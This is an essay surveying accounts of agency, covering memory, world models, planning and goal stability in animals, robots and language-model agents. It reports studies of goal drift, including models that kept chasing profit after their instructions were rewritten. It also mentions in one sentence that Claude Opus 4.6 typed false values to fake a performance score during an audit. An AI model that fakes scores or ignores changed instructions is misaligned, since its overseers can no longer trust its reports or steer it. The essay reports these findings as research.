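The chess program has an exact model of what each legal move does, and it can represent positions twenty moves ahead. It doesn't represent future *needs*, because its goal never changes. It also doesn't hold to a plan, because it searches again before every move and drops the old line if another now scores higher. It needs almost no record of the game beyond the current position.

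The three organisms fit on one ladder, as far as anyone knows. The chess program does not fit, because it has a world model and almost no memory, while the bacterium has a memory and no world model. Whether we put memory or the world model on the lower rung, one of these two agents has skipped it.

An agent can also have the capacity in either of the last two columns without the other. The delivery robot that keeps to its route for ten minutes holds to a plan without representing any future need. We can also imagine a creature that foresees being cold tonight but never commits to a plan, because it makes every decision at the last moment.

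### The price of a profile

Profiles fit these cases better than a ladder does, but they rank far fewer agents. On Dung's account, one agent has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If scores on his five dimensions were unrelated and no two agents ever tied, each agent in a pair would have a (½)⁵ chance of scoring higher on all five, so only one pair in 16 could be ranked. With seven dimensions, it would be one pair in 64. Real scores tend to rise together, so more pairs could be ranked, but adding a dimension can still undo a ranking, and it can't create one between two agents that each already score higher than the other on some dimension.

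The rule also has the awkward consequence that a person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, does not have more agency overall than a bacterium. Dung says that people with the syndrome lack efficacy but score highly on every other dimension, and that bacteria affect the world without human help. He could reply that the person is far ahead on the dimensions that matter most. This is surely true, but the rule doesn't specify which dimensions matter most.

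To rank agents on a single ladder, we have to weight the dimensions. Suppose we give memory a weight of *w* and a world model a weight of 1 − *w*, and score each capacity as 1 if the agent has it and 0 if it doesn't. The bacterium, which has only memory, scores *w*, and the chess program, which has only a world model, scores 1 − *w*. The bacterium therefore ranks higher whenever *w* is more than a half, but we can't work out what *w* should be from facts about either agent.

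A particular job can determine which capacities matter. In the corridor with the lamp, an agent needs some record of the past, and a perfect model of the building would not replace it. When a rat's food has become worthless, representing the link between the lever and the food helps the rat. A weighted score can also mislead, because some jobs need several capacities at once, and a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of another. For most practical purposes, it is therefore better to ask whether an agent has the capacities the job requires than to ask which agent ranks higher.

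### What ladders explain

A defender of ladders can reply that they are meant to explain how one capacity makes the next possible. On this view, the chess program is no counterexample, because its world model, which it has without much memory, came from programmers who had extensive memory themselves. Where there is no designer, a new capacity has to develop from what is already there. As Chai and Railton point out, even the earliest agents had to be able to secure what they needed to survive and reproduce. A good ladder would therefore show how each rung could develop from the one below and why each rung was useful before the next one existed.

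I find this a good defence of some ladders, but anyone who proposes one also has to say how strongly each stage depends on the earlier ones. Clatterbuck's complaint about Dennett's tower was that listing the stages in order isn't enough. Some stages require earlier ones in principle. An agent can't represent its future needs without representing something absent, and it can't reflect on its reasons if it has none. The order of other stages may only reflect what was easy to evolve. Godfrey-Smith sees no reason in principle why an animal couldn't learn from reward without being capable of classical conditioning. He suspects that this never happens because classical conditioning is so useful and so easy to build.

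A ladder of this kind describes the order in which an agent acquired its capacities, so it can be right even when the finished agent seems to lack a lower one. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needs little memory of earlier moves during a game, but it could learn to judge positions only because its network retained something from each practice game. However, its designers gave it the rules of chess, so even its history does not show memory coming before a world model.

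## Where do language-model agents fit?

A *language model* is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. A *language-model agent* is a program that runs such a model repeatedly. In each run, the model writes an action, such as a web search or a file edit. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the text for the next run. To classify such an agent, we first need to know where it keeps information.

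### Weights, context and notes

Suppose a woman tells a shopping agent on Monday that she has moved from Leeds to York. On Friday she asks it to order a lamp.

The model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. They hold general knowledge, such as where York is. They stay the same until someone trains the model again, so the woman's message doesn't change them.

The *context window* is the text the model can take in at once, including its instructions, the conversation and the results of its actions. For each token, the model also computes internal states that it uses to produce later tokens. These states depend only on the weights and the text so far, so a program can discard them and recompute them from the text. If Monday's conversation is still in the context on Friday, the agent can find the address there. But as *The Future is Agentic* (2025) points out, this kind of memory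 does not outlast the session.

The agent can also write "lives in York" to a file or database. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) describes three operations on an agent's memory. *Formation* selects what to keep; *evolution* merges, corrects or discards entries; and *retrieval* brings relevant entries back when the agent chooses an action. If the agent doesn't retrieve the new address on Friday, the entry can't affect where the lamp goes.

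| Place | How long it lasts | What changes it | How the agent reads it back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Until the next training | Training | The network uses them every time it runs |
| Context and computed states | Until the session ends or the program cuts the text | Each new message, result or token | The model attends to earlier tokens |
| Notes and databases | Until someone deletes or overwrites them | The agent or its program writes to them | A search copies entries into the context |

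In 2023, Theodore Sumers and colleagues proposed a different division in a framework called CoALA, which *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) describes as a default reference for the field. CoALA borrows four types of memory from psychology. *Working memory* holds what is currently in the context, *episodic memory* holds dated events, *semantic memory* holds facts, and *procedural memory* holds skills. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that handles returns for a shop. Each request is an episode. After hundreds of requests, the agent might store a general rule, for example that customers who report damage within seven days can get an express replacement.

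The boundary between episodes and facts is hard to draw because someone has to decide when a pattern in the episodes becomes a rule. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) calls the division a useful idealisation even for people, whose memories of events can gradually turn into general knowledge.

Later surveys have changed the scheme. Hu and colleagues replace the four types with three questions: what form a memory takes (text, weights or internal states), what it is for (facts, experience or current work), and how it changes over time. They also stop treating short-term and long-term memory as separate parts of an agent, since one store can serve both purposes. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) keeps the psychological types and adds *sensory memory*, a brief record of sights and sounds that, according to the survey, will probably matter more for robots. *Memory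 for Large Language Models* (2026) instead classifies memory by how the model represents information, whether the information changes as the model runs or through a separate writing process, and how long it lasts. This is closer to what we need here, because whether the agent can still find the woman's address on Friday matters more than whether the address counts as an episode or a fact.

### Memory beyond the present input

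With its weights fixed, a model on its own computes a function from the text in its context to a probability for each possible next token:

p(next token) = f(text in the context)

A language-model agent that acts only on its current context is a reflex agent with a very long observation. If the context includes the line "the lamp at the entrance was green", the agent can choose the correct turn at the junction. If it saw that line only in an earlier session and nobody kept a note, it has to guess.

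The agent as a whole can remember if it keeps notes. *LongMemEval* tests whether a memory system can answer questions about conversations of about 115,000 tokens, including questions about facts that have changed. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports 95.6% on this test for its own system, compared with 71.2% for an older one called Zep. The system's accuracy varied little with the model used, ranging from 92.2% to 95.6% across eight models.

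The system's own makers reported these scores, and *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* cites a survey which found that such results vary with the model that judges the answers. Results were less favorable on *DyadMem* (2026), a newer and harder test of 20 models. When the models were given the right memories, their accuracy ranged from 78.7% to 96.3%. When they had to build and search their own memory store, accuracy averaged 57.4% for proprietary models and 47.7% for open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download.

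Most problems seem to start when the model decides what to store. About half of what the open-weight models stored was correct, but they stored only 15% of what they should have. Retrieval was better. The leading models put a relevant entry first for 85% to 89% of questions, but found less than 63% of all the entries they needed.

A correct answer also doesn't prove that the agent remembered anything. For one system in *DyadMem*, about 8% of the answers that earned credit had no support in the memories it retrieved. An agent that answers correctly may also still act incorrectly. The shopping agent might say "York" when asked for the woman's address and then send the lamp to Leeds. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) observes that the best-known tests check only answers, and introduces one that checks the final state of a simulated world, including whether the agent acted on the latest value of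 a fact.

### Internal states that guide answers

A model might answer questions about spiders from memorised phrases, or by forming a representation of a spider and using it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports experiments on the company's Claude models that distinguish these possibilities. The researchers looked for internal states that make the model more likely to say a given word at some later point. For each layer of the network, they computed

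J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

Here h(t) is the model's internal state at token *t*, and h_final(t′) is its last-layer state at the same or a later token, from which it predicts the next token. J therefore measures how a small change in h(t) would affect the model's later output. The researchers averaged J over a thousand prompts to capture what a state generally makes the model likely to output, rather than its effect in one particular text. Applying J to a state yields a list of words, which they treat as a readout of what the model is representing.

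Researchers gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the readout, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8". When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6", the number of legs on an ant. Claude therefore used the information about the animal in its internal state to produce the answer.

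Another experiment bears on Sterelny's idea of a decoupled representation, which is not tied to one response. The researchers asked Claude for France's capital, language, continent and currency, and each time replaced its pattern for "France" with the one for "China". Claude answered "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan", so one representation apparently served all four questions.

Much of what Claude does is less flexible. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude was reading a Spanish passage, it identified the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When they removed the most active of these patterns throughout a text, Claude was still fluent and could extract facts from passages, but its performance on multi-step problems fell to almost zero.

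*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* notes that the method captures only concepts that correspond to a single token, and calls it an imperfect tool. But the replacement experiments are strong evidence against the older view that language models work only by reproducing surface patterns.

Stored facts, such as how many legs a spider has, are weaker evidence of a world model that guides choice, because they don't show that a model knows what would follow from an action. Chai and Railton judge that language models can simulate answers to "what if?" questions, but that their counterfactual reasoning is still relatively shallow. The theorem that general agents contain world models does not settle whether those models guide choice, because an agent need not use the model that its choices encode. Researchers looking for choices that depend on their consequences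 have studied how language models choose words, since each word limits what can sensibly follow.

### Words that the model has not written yet

A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on such sentences. They count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word causes it to write both that word and earlier words that lead up to it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) sets a similar causal standard.

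Only the largest of the five models reliably wrote "an" when it should have, doing so in over 80% of cases. The two smallest always wrote "a". Hanna and Ameisen found features inside the models that represented the coming noun and partly determined the choice of article. Switching these features off made correct uses of "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly written "a", multiplying the features' activity by five made "an" more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights.

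This plan reaches only one word ahead. To test for a longer plan, Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete rhyming couplets. The largest model found a rhyme about 60% of the time. When the researchers altered its representation of the rhyme at the end of the first line, it switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. But the words it wrote before the rhyme did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach. Near the end of the second line, the model seemed to copy the sound it needed from the first line. A corridor robot that could still see the lamp from the junction could succeed in the same way, without preparing for the turn.

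*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found a similar pattern in other models. Ma and Rui trained probes to read the coming rhyme from a model's internal state at the line break, before it had written the second line. The probes worked well on the largest model in each of three families. They then replaced this state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of completions switched to the other rhyme, although with only five pairs of prompts the true figure could plausibly be from 48% to 78%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect. These two models stored the rhyme at the line break but did not use it there, much as the corridor robot might carry the lamp's brightness to the junction and ignore it.

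Other results give more support to the idea that language models plan ahead. Anthropic reports that Claude represents a rhyme word internally at the start of the line, and that replacing this word changes the whole line. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that steering altered both the rhyme and the words before it in 23 open-weight models. Hanna and Ameisen also saw the earlier words change, but the new words suited the new rhyme no better than the old ones did. Language models can therefore look beyond the next word, but how far ahead they plan varies a lot between models and tasks.

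These future words and the spider are absent things, but in Gärdenfors's terms they are cued, because the first line triggers the rhyme word and the question about webs triggers the spider. An agent passes Brinck and Gärdenfors's later test if it can produce the representation without input that evokes it, and a language model alone never runs without input. An agent that starts work each morning by reading its own notes might pass, if we count the notes as part of the agent.

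Predicting a future word is also different from anticipating a future need. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) mentions agents designed to anticipate what a user will need next, but objects that they are still predicting from the past. All foresight is prediction from the past, including a traveller's expectation that she will be tired tomorrow. A more important difference is that Gulz's anticipatory planner foresees its own needs, while these agents foresee the user's.

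### Do goals last through a long task?

In a stock-trading simulation, researchers give an agent a goal, such as making as much profit as possible, and then send it messages that press it to invest in companies with low emissions instead. The score for *goal drift* is

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in line with the goal − money against it) / total budget

An agent that puts 80% of its budget into profitable stocks and 20% into the others has a drift of 0.2. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) introduced this way of measuring drift. It followed agents over more than 100,000 tokens and found that all of them tended to drift when the task was long and the pressure was strong.

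In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. GPT-4o-mini still drifted, but the others showed zero or near-zero drift for all 30 steps. The finding that every agent drifts under this kind of pressure is therefore out of date.

The newer models were less reliable when they took over from a weaker one. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps, then gave its whole history to another model, which continued for 10 more steps with the original instructions still in the context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini-2.5-Flash generally carried on drifting. Versions of Gemini and Claude that reason in writing before they act usually identified the right goal but often failed to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

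In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its instructions to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, even though that instruction was gone.

An intention in Bratman's sense should withstand ordinary distractions but give way to a good reason. Most of the newer models pass the first half of this test. Those that kept chasing profit fail the second half, because a change of instructions is about as good a reason as such an agent can have. Their persistence looks more like a habit of continuing whatever the record shows. (Some apparent drift has a duller explanation. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the instructions said explicitly that it had to reallocate stocks it already held.)

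In these tests, the goal or the record of pursuing it was always in the context, so the models did not have to find it. Agents that must search for what they were doing can do much worse. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* tested two systems that relied on retrieval to keep track of a task. They completed at most 2 of 128 episodes in each condition, and their most serious type of error was omission. A search for text similar to the current message may miss a step that still needs doing. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* therefore recommends storing at least some of a long task's structure explicitly, where the agent can look it up and change it. Such a record would work much like the stack of plans in Rao and Georgeff's programs, provided the model follows it.

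### Are they agents at all?

These systems obviously qualify as agents in the broad sense used in AI. The dispute is about something more demanding.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, 2024) require an agent's actions and goals to depend on its surroundings, its repertoire of possible actions, and its *accessible history*, meaning what it has learned and achieved as an individual. A cat that has developed a habit of pushing glasses off tables meets this condition. They conclude that the language models of the time were not yet agents. As a way forward, they suggest combining an architecture that Park and colleagues published in 2023 with modules like those of Coscientist, a system that lets a model use laboratory tools.

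The 2024 verdict is now out of date about memory and tools, but less clearly so about goals. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Chai and Railton write that most modern AI agents already have components for reasoning, planning, memory, tool use and continual adaptation. Two shopping agents with the same weights but different notes can now behave differently because of their histories. But Chai and Railton add that people still set most of these agents' goals, so an agent's history shapes how it pursues a goal more than which goal it has.

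In *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) object that adding notes doesn't solve the underlying problem. A normal agent remains identifiable as the same agent over time and acts consistently. A language model keeps no record from one exchange to the next, may answer the same question differently each time, and can behave differently after a small change in wording. Editing the text in its context may erase its earlier commitments.

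Their strongest objection is about wording, and the inherited drift supports it, since a misleading history was enough to change what several models pursued. Randomness is a weaker objection, because a robot that tosses a coin to choose between two equally good routes is no less an agent. Perrier and Bennett also claimed that we cannot reliably identify agentic behaviour in a model's internal activity, but Anthropic's results now provide some evidence against this. As Claude Opus 4.6 typed false values to fake a performance score during an audit, the readout of its internal state included the word "manipulation".

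*Interrogating artificial agency* (Wong, 2025) helps explain why the two sides fail to address each other's arguments. Philosophers usually ask which of an agent's movements are actions, but for an artificial system we first have to ask whether it can act at all. Wong distinguishes two ways to answer this. We can take an *architectural* approach, starting from clear cases of agents, such as people, and looking for similar mechanisms, or a *behavioural* approach, asking whether we can make sense of what the system does without treating it as an agent. Perrier and Bennett rely heavily on architecture, while someone who has watched an agent fix a program over several hours is more likely to start from its behaviour. With profiles like those of Dung and of Chai and Railton, we don't need a single verdict on whether a system is an agent.

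### The model or the whole system?

These disagreements are partly about what to classify. The model alone, the model with a running context, and the model with notes and tools fall into different classes.

| | Model alone, given one short prompt | Model with a running context | Model with notes and tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory beyond the present input | None | Until the session ends or the text is cut | For as long as the notes last, if it stores and retrieves the right things |
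| World model used for choice | Some evidence, mostly over short distances | It can also compare options in writing | It can also try things out, for example by running a program |
| Absent things | Yes, but the prompt triggers them | Yes, and its own earlier text can trigger them | Yes, and its own notes can trigger them |
| Stable intentions | None that outlast the answer | Often, though a misleading history can displace them | A written plan can last for months, if the model reads and follows it |

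This resembles the reflex robot that left chalk marks on the floor, except that engineers design language-model agents to work this way. Whether the notes are part of the agent is a general question about where agents end, but researchers can find out what the model and the notes each contribute by changing one and keeping the other. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) tests models that read the whole conversation history separately from agents that use an external store. It also uses the same model in every agent with a store, so that differences between them come from the memory system.

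*Agent Zero Memory* instead kept the store and changed the model, which made little difference to what the agent could remember. But when Menon and colleagues kept the text and changed the model, GPT-5.1 returned to the original goal and Qwen3-235B did not. An engineer who replaces the model in a shopping agent can therefore expect it to still remember that the woman lives in York, but should test again whether it follows her instructions.

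## Can behaviour show what kind of representation an agent has?

A researcher can read the notes that a language-model agent keeps, but may have only behaviour to study with a wild animal or a program whose code is secret. Behaviour can show that an agent has at least a certain amount of memory, but not what form the memory takes.

### Counting memory states from outside

Suppose we watch an unfamiliar robot in the corridor. The lamp shows one of eight colours, the junction has eight exits, and the robot always takes the same exit after a given colour, with a different exit for each colour. If it reached the junction in the same memory state after green as after red, its policy would choose the same exit, because the observation there is also the same. The exits differ, so the two memory states must differ. This applies to every pair of colours, so the robot has at least eight memory states,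 or three bits of memory.

In general, if an agent responds differently to the same later inputs after each of *n* histories, it has at least *n* memory states. The responses don't have to be correct. A robot that always takes the wrong exit, but a different one for each colour it saw earlier, has at least as many memory states as there are colours.

There don't have to be eight responses either. Suppose the junction has only two exits and a sign with one of three shapes, and the robot turns left (L) or right (R) as follows:

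| Sign at the junction | Colour 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circle | L | L | L | L | R | R | R | R |
| Square | L | L | R | R | L | L | R | R |
| Triangle | L | R | L | R | L | R | L | R |

We could infer only two memory states from the robot's turns at any one sign. But for any two colours, at least one sign makes the robot turn different ways. Since the robot can't predict which sign is coming, it must be in a different memory state after each colour.

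We need to repeat the test, because a robot that chose randomly among eight exits would take a different exit on each run in about one in 400 series of eight runs. The chance that it would then make the same choices in the same order in a second series is about one in 17 million.

Differences in how *often* an agent does something prove less. A robot with one bit of memory could set it to "left" 10% of the time after the first of eight colours, 20% after the second, and so on. It would then turn left with eight different frequencies using only two memory states.

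The result also gives only a minimum for how much the robot stores. The robot may store a great deal that never affects its choices, or that would affect them only in a test nobody has tried.

### The same behaviour from different machines

Three robots could all pass the eight-colour test. The first looks up its entire history in a table. The second is an automaton with eight numbered states. The third is a knowledge-level agent, which stores a sentence about the lamp and infers which exit to take. If the corridor is never longer than the table covers, no sequence of lamps and junctions will make them behave differently from one another.

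Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) uses an imaginary machine to argue that sensible conversation doesn't prove intelligence. People could type only finitely many conversations in an hour. Block imagines programmers listing all those in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each later sentence, it does the same with the conversations that begin with everything typed so far. The machine could reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

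Block extends the argument to a robot. If its senses can distinguish only finitely many inputs, like a camera with a fixed number of black and white dots, programmers could in principle list every sequence of inputs it might receive in a given time. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He doesn't require the process to be like ours, and would count Martians with very different minds as intelligent.

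Block's machine has plenty of memory, since it keeps track of the whole conversation, but its behaviour doesn't show whether it looks up its replies or works them out. Similarly, behaviour doesn't show whether the apes that took a hook for later use were planning or had learned to value hooks. Models can be recovered from an agent's policy, like the causal models in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), but the agent's choices don't show in what form it stores the model.

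### How large would the table be?

A defender of behavioural evidence can reply that nobody could build Block's machine. Suppose the person typing can choose among 1,000 sentences at each turn, and the machine stores one reply to every possible sequence. It needs 10³⁰ replies for the tenth turn alone. For the 27th, it needs 10⁸¹, more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

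The corridor robot's table grows in the same way if we add windows that are light or dark at random. With 20 windows, there are 8 × 2²⁰ possible histories, so the table needs about 8.4 million rows for the junction. With 50 windows, it needs about nine quadrillion. The automaton still needs only eight states, because the windows don't affect which exit is correct.

This reply helps us interpret real behaviour. If a small device copes with long and varied histories, it can't be looking them all up, so it must ignore differences that don't matter or compute its responses. The reply doesn't refute Block, though, because he needs only a conceivable machine to show that sensible behaviour and intelligence are different things.

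We can learn a little more from an agent's size when it has to combine facts. An agent that remembers 20 independent yes-or-no facts needs about a million memory states, whatever format it uses. A list of the right response to each state would need about a million rows, whereas a program that stored each fact separately might need only a few rules. If the agent is too small to hold the list, it probably stores the facts in separate parts. We still couldn't tell whether those parts are sentences, points on a map or something else.

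### Looking inside

Researchers can learn more by examining the agent's internals. As with the Sokoban network, they can use a probe to show that information is present and an intervention to show that the agent uses it.

Both methods leave questions open. In the original corridor, green always means that the reward is on the left, so a probe that seems to detect the colour may be detecting the side instead. The researcher could separate the two by building some corridors in which green means right. Even then, the probe would not show whether the robot ever uses the information.

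A failed probe also doesn't show that the information is absent. Suppose the robot sets one switch at random, then sets a second switch to match the first if it saw green and to differ if it saw red. A probe that reads only one of the switches will do no better than chance at identifying the colour, but a probe that compares them will be right every time.

If a researcher flips the robot's memory from "left" to "right" and it turns right, the memory affects the turn, but we still can't tell whether it describes the world or directs the robot's action. The change may also have put the robot into a state that it would never enter by itself. To help rule out mere disruption, Bush and colleagues also tried adding random activity as a comparison.

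An intervention that has no effect is hard to interpret too. If the robot keeps three copies of the colour and follows the majority, changing one copy will not affect which way it turns, although it uses all three. The researcher would have to change two copies at once to see an effect.

Changing what an agent has stored can also give evidence about the format of its representation. Changing one entry in a delivery robot's table of turns should change one trip, while moving one street on its map should change every trip that uses that street. A change in one trip is consistent with either design, so the researcher has to check many trips after a single change.

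### Does a notebook count?

Before looking inside an agent, we have to decide what counts as part of it. Suppose a man with a very poor memory sees the lamp, writes its colour in a notebook and reads the note at the junction. He takes a different exit for each of the eight colours.

The number of memory states depends on what we include in the agent, as it did with the robot that left chalk marks. The man and his notebook together have at least eight. If we treat the man alone as the agent, the page is part of what he sees at the junction, so his choices don't show that he remembers anything.

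Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a notebook can be part of a person's mind if they rely on it as other people rely on memory. Someone who disagrees can still accept every prediction about what the person would do if they lost the notebook. The dispute is about whether to call the notebook part of their memory, which may matter a good deal in deciding whether taking it is theft or something closer to an injury.

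Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the boundary is one of several choices an observer must make. They start from a definition of agency with four conditions and argue that we can't apply any of them without first adopting some standard.

| To be an agent, a system must | The observer has to choose | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Be separate from its surroundings | Where to draw the boundary | A person's stick may be part of the person or part of the world |
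| Be the source of its actions | Which causes to include | A wall falls, but the push came from a wrecking ball |
| Have a goal | What makes a goal meaningful | A broken thermostat always sets a room to 20° |
| Adapt | Which changes count as adapting | A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs |

Together, these choices make up a *frame of reference*. Whether a system is an agent therefore depends on the frame, much as a passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it from the train or the platform.

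Behaviour alone can't identify a system's goal. A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with anything the system does, because it makes every action equally good. To rule out such a reward, an observer needs some further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations that predict well.

Although we have to choose a frame, the choice isn't necessarily arbitrary, since some frames may be much more useful than others. Abel and colleagues do call it arbitrary, but they acknowledge that it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and they offer a philosophical argument rather than a formal proof. Once we have chosen a frame, the answer may no longer be up to us. For example, if we count the notebook as part of the agent, no further choice can reduce the eight memory states to seven.

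### Memory as a short description

*A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) proposes that when we say an agent has memory or a *theory of mind* (the ability to represent what others think), we are choosing a compressed description of its behaviour. One way to choose between such descriptions is by whether they predict behaviour well enough to justify their complexity.

We can make this exact by counting bits. Recording which of eight equally common exits a robot took requires three bits per run. Suppose it takes 60 bits to say that the robot remembers the lamp's colour and to list the exit for each colour. We can then work out every exit from the lamp, so we don't need to record the exits separately. The two descriptions are equally long after 20 runs, and after a thousand runs the one that mentions memory is 2,940 bits shorter.

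The same test applies to theory of mind. If a jay moves its food whenever another bird has watched it hide the food, the rule "move the food if another bird watched" is enough to explain the behaviour. The explanation that the jay represents what the other bird knows is more complicated, and is worth adopting only if it predicts something new, for example that the jay will leave the food alone when a screen blocked the other bird's view.

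Hallgren's main example is a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest path through a maze to food. A control theorist might model the density of its living material in each tube, ρᵢ, like this:

dρᵢ/dt = α(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ) + β Σⱼ (ρⱼ − ρᵢ)

The first term moves the density towards a target, ρᵢ*, which depends on the available food, and the second evens out the density between neighbouring tubes. The model's only memory is the present densities. A cognitive scientist might deny that the organism is an agent, while a developmental biologist might describe it as pursuing a goal through many local decisions. These descriptions lead to different predictions, for instance about whether the organism will cope with a new kind of disturbance.

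Part of the disagreement is about what "memory" means. The densities persist and affect what happens later, so they are a memory state in the agent loop's sense, even if a cognitive scientist would not call them memory.

Hallgren also accepts that an agent needs memory to act as well as possible if it can't see everything that matters to its choice. He attributes this to the mathematics of the task rather than to the habits of any discipline. An observer can leave memory out of a description, but in the eight-colour corridor that description won't predict the exits.

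A critic might object that ants follow their scent trails in the same way whether an economist calls the trails price signals, a biologist calls the colony a superorganism, or a cognitive scientist says that the colony processes information. On this view, the descriptions give information about the people who use them, and can be helpful or unhelpful but not true or false.

On Hallgren's approach, the ants can behave the same way under all of these descriptions, and none of the descriptions has to reveal their true nature. A description can still fail, because the ants' behaviour doesn't depend on how we describe it. If the economist's model predicts that most workers will switch to a richer patch within an hour and they don't, the model is wrong about the ants. This reply is less effective if two descriptions always give the same predictions. We can then prefer the shorter one, but a realist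 about representation would still want to look inside the colony, because a description's brevity doesn't show that the colony contains anything corresponding to its terms.

### Would it have acted differently?

A description that fits a system's behaviour may still credit the system with abilities it lacks. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. Judged only by the result, the rock seems perfectly suited to the goal of stopping the water, but it would not change size if the pipe were wider.

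"Discovering Agents" proposes that a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. It presents this as an improvement on an earlier definition by Orseau and colleagues, under which an agent's behaviour is easy to compress once we know its objective. That definition can wrongly count a rock as an agent, and it doesn't work for very simple choices, because a single yes-or-no decision can't be compressed further.

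Their main example is a mouse on an icy floor with a square to its left and another to its right. It ends up on the side it chooses 75% of the time and slips to the other side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 30%. If the ice then changes so that the mouse slips to the other side 75% of the time, choosing left gives it the 70% chance that choosing right gave before. The mouse passes the test if it switches to left once it has had time to learn about the ice. Moving the cheese instead should also make it switch, but if we change both the ice and the cheese, it should keep choosing right.

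An ordinary thermostat fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency because it doesn't adapt when its actions have different effects. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn the cooler on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. For the same reason, they generally count the training of a reinforcement learning system as an agent, but not the fixed policy it produces.

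The test detects whether an agent is sensitive to consequences, not which kind of representation it has. A mouse with only cached values would pass after enough slips, and so would a mouse with a model of the ice. The corridor robot would fail if its rules were fixed, however many colours it could remember, because it would go to the wrong exit every time if somebody reversed its steering.

The result also depends on which variables the researcher includes and how detailed the model is. If the model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the method will identify the mouse's position as its goal. In an *actor-critic* system, one part of a program chooses actions and another rates them. A detailed model of this system shows two agents with different goals, while a coarser one shows a single agent.

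The method in *Discovering Agents* also requires knowing how each variable depends on the others, such as how slippery the ice is. A commenter on an online summary of the paper argues that if nobody can change or measure such a dependence separately, it may exist only in the modeller's imagination. Kenton and colleagues themselves advise using only variables that one clearly knows how to measure and change. This is easy to do in a simulation, but much harder with a wild animal.

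The verdict on fixed policies also needs to be applied carefully, because many agents can now learn while they run. A language-model agent with fixed weights may still change what it does when it reads that two of its commands have swapped effects. To test such an agent fairly, a researcher has to let it find out about the change and then check whether its choices shift in the right direction.
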